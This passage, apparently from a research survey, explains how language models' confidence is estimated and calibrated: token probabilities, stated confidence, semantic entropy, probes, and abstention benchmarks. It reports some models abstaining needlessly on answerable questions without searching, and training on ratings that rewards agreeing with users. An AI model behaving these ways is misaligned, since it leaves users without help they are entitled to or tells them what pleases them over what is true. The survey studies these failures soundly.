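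Whether hallucination is inevitable depends largely on whether "I don't know" counts as one. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its research, says hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a competing proof by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer, and show that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Under that definition, abstaining is also a hallucination unless the true answer happens to be "I don't know". The two results are therefore compatible, and for the tenant an abstention is clearly better than a wrong deadline. *The System Hallucination Scale* also describes how training on human ratings can cause errors, because raters prefer answers that agree with the user and the training rewards that agreement. Benchmark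 reform would not remove this source of error.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so an open rubric tests a situation that seldom arises. Their scoring also treats all errors alike, although they note that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student.

### From a theorem to a deployed model

A hospital or law firm choosing a model cannot use any of these theorems to calculate its error rate. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound for arbitrary facts depends on how many facts appear once in the training data, which a buyer usually cannot count, and on the miscalibration term δ, which later training changes. If 20% of the facts appear once but δ is 0.3, the bound is negative, so it rules out nothing. Their paper reproduces OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement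 learning and less so afterwards, so a small δ is a poor assumption for a finished product. Even a large bound would not identify which answers are wrong.

Conformal guarantees are easier to apply in practice because the buyer can supply the sample. But the proof assumes exchangeability, just as proofs about detecting unfamiliar inputs assume other conditions, and the buyer has to check that assumption against recent cases. If a system has 90% coverage, 200 newly checked cases should contain about 20 misses, and 35 would be strong evidence that something has changed. This check could miss a change confined to the tenant's county, which would supply only about 10 of the 200 cases. If the system missed all 10 and its other results stayed the same, the total would rise only from about 20 to 29, which could still be chance.

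## Four ways to obtain a confidence estimate from a language model

Chow's rule and conformal prediction need a score for each answer, which a language model doesn't supply by default. An engineer can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, ask the model to state its confidence, generate several answers and measure how well they agree, or train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) as input.

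| Method | Access needed | Extra computing | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each word | Almost none | False statements in predictable wording |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words | Errors that get the model's usual high number |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, in the simplest version | About ten extra answers, plus comparisons | The same wrong answer every time |
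| Probe | Activations | Almost none once trained | Kinds of error absent from its training labels |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In logarithms,

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

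The model computes these numbers anyway, so the method takes almost no extra computation. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but is less reliable for free text, where the result also depends on the wording. If the tenant's assistant replies "Thirty days", with probabilities of 0.55 for "thirty" and 0.98 for "days", the product is 0.54. If it writes "You have thirty days to appeal" instead, the four extra words have probabilities of, say, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the product falls to 0.22 even though the uncertainty about the deadline hasn't changed.

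The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens. This gives 0.73 per token for the short reply and 0.78 for the long one. The long reply now looks safer because its easy words raise the average despite the doubtful one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this average in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

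The score is still informative. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without reasoning first, and the average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.75. The score's weakness is that it measures how predictable the text is, so a misconception that is common in the training data can score highly.

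Reasoning before answering also biases a model's token probabilities. If the reasoning ends with "so the limit must be thirty days", the word "thirty" in the final answer gets a probability near 100% because the model is repeating itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this bias, which interfered with a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

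One way around this is to score the reasoning itself. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) follows DeepConf, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens at each step. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 score 2.31, so a higher score means more confidence. Such scores may partly reflect the length of the reasoning, and *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) cites earlier findings that shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct.

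Access to token probabilities is also shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most 5 candidate tokens, down from 20 for GPT-4o.

### Stated confidence

Alternatively, the prompt can tell the model to answer and then state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes a few tokens. Early results were poor. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most of the numbers were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna had an average ECE above 0.377.

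Newer models are better calibrated but still use few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three favourite values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave "100" to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. As with System A, no threshold can pick out the errors in that group. (The averages must hide large differences between the question sets. Pooling the answers at Gemini's overall accuracy of 78% would cap its AUROC at about 0.57, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79.)

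Dai and Wang got better results with a scale of 0 to 20, which raised the ratio of *meta-d′* to *d′* from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. They calculate both *meta-d′* and *d′* from the confidence numbers, though, so their ratio does not compare confidence with ability at the task the way the psychologists' version does. Changing the range to 60–100 did not help, since the models still chose numbers near the top.

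Stated confidence contains information beyond token probabilities. In the Gemma experiment, six measures based on log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. Even so, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was a slightly worse signal than log-probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

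The wording of the request affects calibration. Hsiao had ten models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past. The warning cut calibration error by 3.6 percentage points on average in five newer models, with no loss of accuracy. In five older ones, it cut the error by 4.5 points but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Hsiao also found that on recent GPT models, stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities when the judging task was subjective. He excluded tasks with checkable answers, so the result may not apply to a question about a court deadline.

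Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may work better. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate them from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including the effort required and the model's ability. Effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, although picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks. Ability and confidence did better on tasks that depend on recall, such as the tenant's question.

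### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model invents an answer, it will often invent a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary:

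1. Put the question to the model ten times, at a setting that allows the answers to vary. Generate one more answer at a setting that favours the likeliest words, and treat this as the answer to assess.
2. Take the ten answers in turn. Ask a language model whether the new answer, read together with the question, entails the first answer in an existing group, and whether that answer entails the new one. If both hold, add the new answer to the group. If no group matches, start another.
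3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total so that the groups' shares sum to 1. If the model doesn't return probabilities, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares *p*:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{\text{groups}} p \,\ln p$$

Suppose seven of the assistant's ten answers mean thirty days, two mean ten days and one means fourteen. With the simpler version of step 3, the entropy is

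$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30.

The grouping prevents differences in wording from counting as doubt. "Thirty days" and "You have thirty days" fall into one group, whereas an entropy over exact wordings would count them as different answers. But the grouping can also split answers that belong together. In one example, some answers gave a television service's full launch date and others gave only the year. A year does not entail a full date, so the method separated them and raised a false alarm.

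Like faithful uncertainty, semantic entropy needs no answer key and so cannot detect a consistent error. Ten answers of "thirty days" give an entropy of 0 whether the correct limit is thirty days or ten. Taking more samples hardly helps, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time will give it in all ten samples of a batch about 90% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not detect errors learned from bad training data or systematic failures of reasoning. Such errors are not rare. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and others that found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks.

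The main experiment covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True), a method that shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to "true". Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers and between 18 and 90 entailment checks per question, depending on how many groups the answers form.

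Later results are less favourable to semantic entropy. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven methods on four small Llama and Qwen models and three question sets, with people judging the answers. Semantic entropy did not come first in any of the twelve comparisons.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Samples can also disagree because the question leaves out a necessary detail. Suppose the tenant doesn't say where she lives, and the limit is ten days in one county and thirty in the next. An assistant that has both rules right might answer "ten" five times and "thirty" five times, for an entropy of 0.69. If she names her county but the assistant lacks the rule, its guesses might split the same way and give the same entropy. The assistant should ask where she lives in the first case and look up the rule in the second.

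Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the data or the question, and epistemic when it comes from limited information. Semantic entropy adds the two together, as its inventors acknowledge. Token probabilities also mix them, since "thirty" gets a probability of about one half in both cases. A simple way to tell them apart is to clarify the question and sample again. If the entropy falls to 0 once the assistant knows the county, the cause was ambiguity, and if it stays at 0.69, the assistant lacks the knowledge.

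There is only thin evidence that the mixture makes confidence less useful on ambiguous questions. With Qwen 7B, the best method that Ilia and Aziz tried had an AUROC of 0.84 on unambiguous questions and 0.68 on ambiguous ones. Llama 3B showed a smaller drop, from 0.79 to 0.70. Llama 8B showed almost no difference, and the smallest Qwen model did slightly better on the ambiguous questions. Each figure is based on only 100 answers.

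### Long answers

A single confidence score is of little use for a whole paragraph. If a reply contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The tenant can't tell from that number whether to doubt the statute, the filing fee or the deadline. The conformal method that deletes doubtful claims also needs a separate confidence score for each claim.

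Generating the paragraph again and comparing the versions doesn't solve this, because one version may begin with a person's family and another with her career, even though the model may be confident in all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into factual claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times. Farquhar and colleagues then compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and average it over the questions for that claim.

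The method was tested on 150 claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. It had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or simply asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. However, when each method removed the 20% of claims it rated most doubtful, the text left by P(True) was slightly more accurate. The procedure is also too slow for a warning that should appear while the reply is still being written, because ten claims with two questions each would require 60 extra answers.

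### Probes

A probe can score each token as the model produces it. For a token with activations **h**, the simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. This adds almost no computing to the model's normal work, but somebody first has to label a large number of errors.

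*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations. The researchers asked models for detailed answers on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. Each name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The researchers also trained a stronger version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. Adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes kept the effect small.

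The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test | Token perplexity | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were. The probes performed no worse on medical text and only a little worse on mathematics, which contains no names or dates to flag. Their lead was less consistent on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the simple probe did slightly worse than token entropy on trivia and worse than semantic entropy on mathematics.

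These results are better than earlier ones suggested. In the 2024 experiments, a simple classifier on the model's final activations had an average AUROC of 0.687 and got worse when tested on questions from a different set than it was trained on. Training on long, varied text may explain part of the improvement. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long text, however much trivia they added, while probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia. But medicine is full of names and numbers that a web search can check, so probes that work there may not work on a lease with unusual terms.

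A probe attached to one model can also detect errors in text written by another. Its AUROC on that text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. A law firm that uses a closed model could therefore pass the replies through an open model with a probe attached, though this requires an extra run. The result also suggests that probes mostly respond to signs of error that any model can detect, rather than to information available only to the model that wrote the text.

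A probe can do better than the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

The accuracy is still too low for unattended use. Suppose medical replies contain 1,000 names and dates, of which 200 are invented. If the stronger probe is set to flag 10% of the genuine ones, it catches about 142 of the 200 invented ones and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold, and found that when this reduced false answers meaningfully, it also removed about half of the correct ones. The probes target invented items, so they may miss a reply that says a real court applied a real statute when it never did.

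Errors in the labels limit what the probe can learn and how accurately its performance can be measured. Claude's labels matched a human annotator's on 84% of 50 items. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The same procedure labelled both the training and test text, so if the probe learned to repeat Claude's mistakes, the test would score them as correct.

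### How comparisons between methods go wrong

The reliability of an AUROC depends on how accurately the answers were marked right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% left this marking to an automated judge, such as a language model or a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Only 23% of the papers with automated judges had checked them against human judgments.

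Even random mistakes by a judge distort the ranking, because they lower the scores of good methods most. Suppose a perfect method places 700 right answers above 300 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. If the judge mislabels 10% of the answers at random, the measured AUROC drops to about 0.87. A useless method scores 0.5 with or without the mistakes, so the gap between the two methods shrinks.

Real judges do worse than this because their mistakes are not random. For Llama 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence was the best of the seven methods, with an AUROC of 0.92 according to human labels. Under judges of middling quality, it fell to 0.70 and ranked about fourth. For Qwen 7B, entropy over exact wordings was the worst method, at 0.67, but under the poorest judges it scored about 0.96 and ranked at or near the top. Earlier work by Santilli and others found that length can produce this kind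 of error. A long but correct answer has a low probability, so the method gives it low confidence. The answer also shares few words with a short reference, so the judge marks it wrong, and the method is credited with catching an error.

A judge that usually agrees with people may still rank the methods wrongly. Judges of similar accuracy produced quite different rankings, because the ranking depends on whether a judge's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz recommend having people label a small sample and checking that the judge ranks the methods as the human labels do.

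No method was reliably best when judged against those human labels. Stated confidence, P(True) and a measure of how rarely other samples contradict the answer each ranked first in three of the twelve comparisons, and versions of token probability ranked first in the other three. The contradiction measure also ranked last twice. Each comparison used only 100 answers, so some of these rankings are probably due to chance. A hospital or law firm would have to repeat the test on its own questions before choosing a method.

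## Benchmark tests of calibration and abstention

Published benchmarks are the easiest source of evidence on how well current models judge their own answers. Most use the model's stated confidence, which requires only text. The results differ widely. On one benchmark, the best models do about as well as a person, while on others, a leading model's near-certain answers are wrong about one time in six.

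### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 four-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds, which were written for the test and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. In one spatial puzzle, someone puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over, and the task is to work out where the marble ends up. Mathematics questions chain several calculations, so that one slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The answer to a word-lookup question is a particular word in a well-known book. Unknowable questions concern facts that a passer-by could have checked but a model could not, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

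Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and gave the probability that each answer was right. The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The last column below, added here for comparison, gives the score each model would get if it stated its own average accuracy after every answer.

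| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
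| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The last four models in the table and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227) scored worse than 0.1875. Such a score doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.22, because its results are harder to predict than those of a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 scored better than it would have by always stating its average accuracy (the last column), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its confidence numbers were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it would have cut its score by a third by writing "55%" every time.

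In the last column, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its constant by 0.040, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.079 and the human tester by 0.103. Much of Gemini's good score therefore comes from getting more questions right. The human also had the lowest ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models beat the human on the Brier score, but the margin was 0.002, less than the variation in the models' own scores between runs.

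The human was one volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question, so the comparison is little evidence about people in general. The format also helps the models. The prompt told them that a confidence of 25 meant a random guess, which is nearly the right number for an unknowable question. The tenant who asks about her appeal supplies no answer options and no such hint. The models guessed right on unknowable questions much more than a quarter of the time, which suggests that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

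ConfidenceBench treats a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which worsens a good model's Brier score and improves a bad one's. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals on the test came from models declining to quote copyrighted books.

### Near-certainty in a financial data room

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in an audit that looked more like office work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez (2026) of the company Toryx tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. A question could require finding which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date, then the clause on concentration, then the fund's current value. The models searched the folder with software tools and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer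 in the "clean" condition and all the documents in the "buried" condition.

Even in the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.9% and was right 85.2% of the time. In the buried condition the models differed more:

| Buried condition | Accuracy on all answers | Answers given at least 90% confidence | Mean confidence of those | Share of those that were right |
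|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 103 of 123 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 74.0% | 101 of 123 | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.9% | 81 of 122 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 80.5% | 85 of 123 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 76 of 123 | 94.0% | 93.4% |

A firm that escalates every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would let through fewer errors with Qwen3.8-Max than with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Qwen makes more errors overall. Escalating Qwen's 47 answers below that threshold leaves 5 of its 32 errors among the other 76 answers, a rate of about 7%. Escalating GPT-5.6 Sol's five leaves 22 errors among 118 answers, or 19%.

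The 123 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 123 different questions would be, because they come from 41 questions asked three times each. The grading program was also too strict and could reject "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient version changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right, about four for each model in each condition. Two of the 41 questions were faulty, which could account for up to six more errors. But bad grading can't plausibly explain the size of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 21 recorded errors in the clean condition. For 98.5% to be accurate, 19 of those would have to be right answers.

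It matters more for another of Sánchez's figures. In the buried condition, the models reported at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, but a provisional regrading lowers that share to about half.

### The same models on other tasks

Results for 2026 models on other tasks range from near-perfect calibration to severe overconfidence:

| Task | Model | Confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points |
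|---|---|---|
| Financial data room, clean | GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.6 |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Detecting hallucinations in text | GPT-6 Sol | +16 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions that involve images | Claude Sonnet 5 | +10.1 |
| Naming the author of a text | Claude Opus 5.5 | −2.0 |
| Naming the author of a text | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3.0 |
| Naming the author of a text | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about +38 |

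*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reported GPT-5.6 Sol's excellent result on portraits and found that models tested in July were much better calibrated than most tested in June. The improvement does not extend to every task. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 points.

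How well a model is calibrated may depend more on the questions than on the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models as detectors of hallucinations and found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for only 15%. The best-calibrated model on a leaderboard may therefore be badly calibrated on a buyer's own cases.

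Overconfident forecasts can still help to rank cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its chance for each. The model then attempted 87 of them. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that it had already excluded the problems it thought it would probably fail to settle.

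### Humanity's Last Exam and its faulty answers

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make a model appear overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, but the key is wrong for 100 of the questions. If the errors are spread evenly, about 90 right answers are marked wrong. Measured accuracy falls to about 81%, so a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 9 points.

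Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, has this problem on a large scale. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked the questions, accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The table gives results on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only items where the experts changed the question or the answer. The exam's calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does, so its values are not comparable with the ECEs above.

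| | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, corrected items | Calibration error, corrected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

On the corrected items, calibration error fell by more than half for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set it fell by only 7 to 10 points, so most of the miscalibration remained. The corrections may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the checkers used answers from several models to find and repair faulty items, although human experts made the final decisions. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models tested.

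Overconfidence also appears where a program can check every answer, so faulty answer keys cannot fully explain it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in chains of equations and found widespread miscalibration, mostly overconfidence.

### How hard questions produce overconfidence

A perfectly calibrated system can look overconfident just because the test is hard. Suppose half of a system's usual questions are easy and half are hard, and it answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. It correctly identifies whether a question is easy or hard only 75% of the time. When a question looks easy, the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%. When it looks hard, the chance is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 60%. If the system states these percentages as its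 confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on its usual questions.

If the same system answers only the hard questions, it reports 60% confidence on three quarters of them and 80% on the rest, for an average of 65%, but only half its answers are right. It therefore appears overconfident by 15 percentage points. On only the easy questions, it reports 75% confidence on average and gets 90% right, so it appears underconfident by 15 points.

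People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same pattern in 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT.

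LifeEval, one of the six sets, varies only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at death, and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. For the 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 points while the real probability rose by 82. If both change linearly between these margins, they are equal at about 66%, so the same models would look overconfident on a test harder than that and underconfident on an easier one.

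The earlier example shows that a good system can produce this pattern when it can't tell how hard a question is. That explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval, because the margin is given in the question. The models didn't adjust their confidence enough to information they had been given.

Hard questions do not always have this effect. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time, and its confidence averaged 14.9%. Only 0.4% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 43%.

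How a test is built can add to the effect. Developers of hard tests often discard questions that current models answer correctly. If a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and the developer keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its accuracy on those questions is zero and it appears overconfident by 80 percentage points. Later models that share its misconceptions will look overconfident too. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy and an explanation of how the questions were chosen.

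### Tests of abstention

A confidence score leaves its recipient to decide whether to rely on the answer, whereas abstention tests examine whether the model itself declines to answer. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which models answered too often despite a stated penalty for errors, used questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) focused on questions that have no answer, or none that the model can give responsibly.

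The benchmark combines 20 datasets. Some questions omit an essential detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, are ambiguous or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The datasets also include answerable questions, to detect models that abstain from everything. A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", adds a caveat or asks for the missing detail.

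The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which ranged from nearly all in one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none in a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones from the same family. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences between models could be due to the judge's mistakes.

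These models date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent models abstain readily when the answer form offers that option. *EarthRecord* (2026) is an independent test with questions about satellite images, in which models can answer "insufficient evidence". That answer is correct for 12 of the questions, and each was asked three times. Ten models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 5.

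Some of OpenAI's newest models abstain too much on the same test. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained 58.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8.1%. In numbers of attempts, this gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |

GPT-6 Sol has higher ordinary accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra made 24 fewer errors and abstained 62 more times. Astra is therefore the better choice when an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an abstention, which would be true for the tenant's deadline and for most medical questions.

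However, many of Astra's abstentions were avoidable. Across a larger group of questions that required recognising things in images, it abstained on 25 in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. When Astra and two related models abstained, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and mostly had not opened an image. Requiring models to search before abstaining might therefore recover many right answers.

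A good test has to catch both needless abstention and failure to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) proposes testing for both with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appears once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place, and both versions include an "abstain" option. A model that tends to abstain on hard questions will do so in both versions, whereas one that detects the missing answer will abstain only in the second.

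### Does reasoning help?

Results from ConfidenceBench and AbstentionBench seem to conflict on whether reasoning before answering makes a model more reliable. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort broadly improves calibration. On AbstentionBench, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

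The result for GPT-5 is weak evidence because high effort did no better than standard, and the scores at low effort varied considerably from run to run. ECE, which does not measure discrimination, hardly changed with effort (0.078 at low, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high).

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* provides stronger evidence that reasoning improves calibration. On LifeEval, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models, even though both groups were about equally accurate and both were prompted to reason step by step. The reasoning models' confidence also responded much more to changes in difficulty. But the groups differed in size and age as well as in training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

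AbstentionBench is the better comparison for this purpose because it compares each reasoning model with the model it was trained from. The drop in abstention appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training covered. Tülu, a separate series of models, showed a similar drop after training that rewarded answers a program verified as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long the reasoning model s1.1 could think. More time improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

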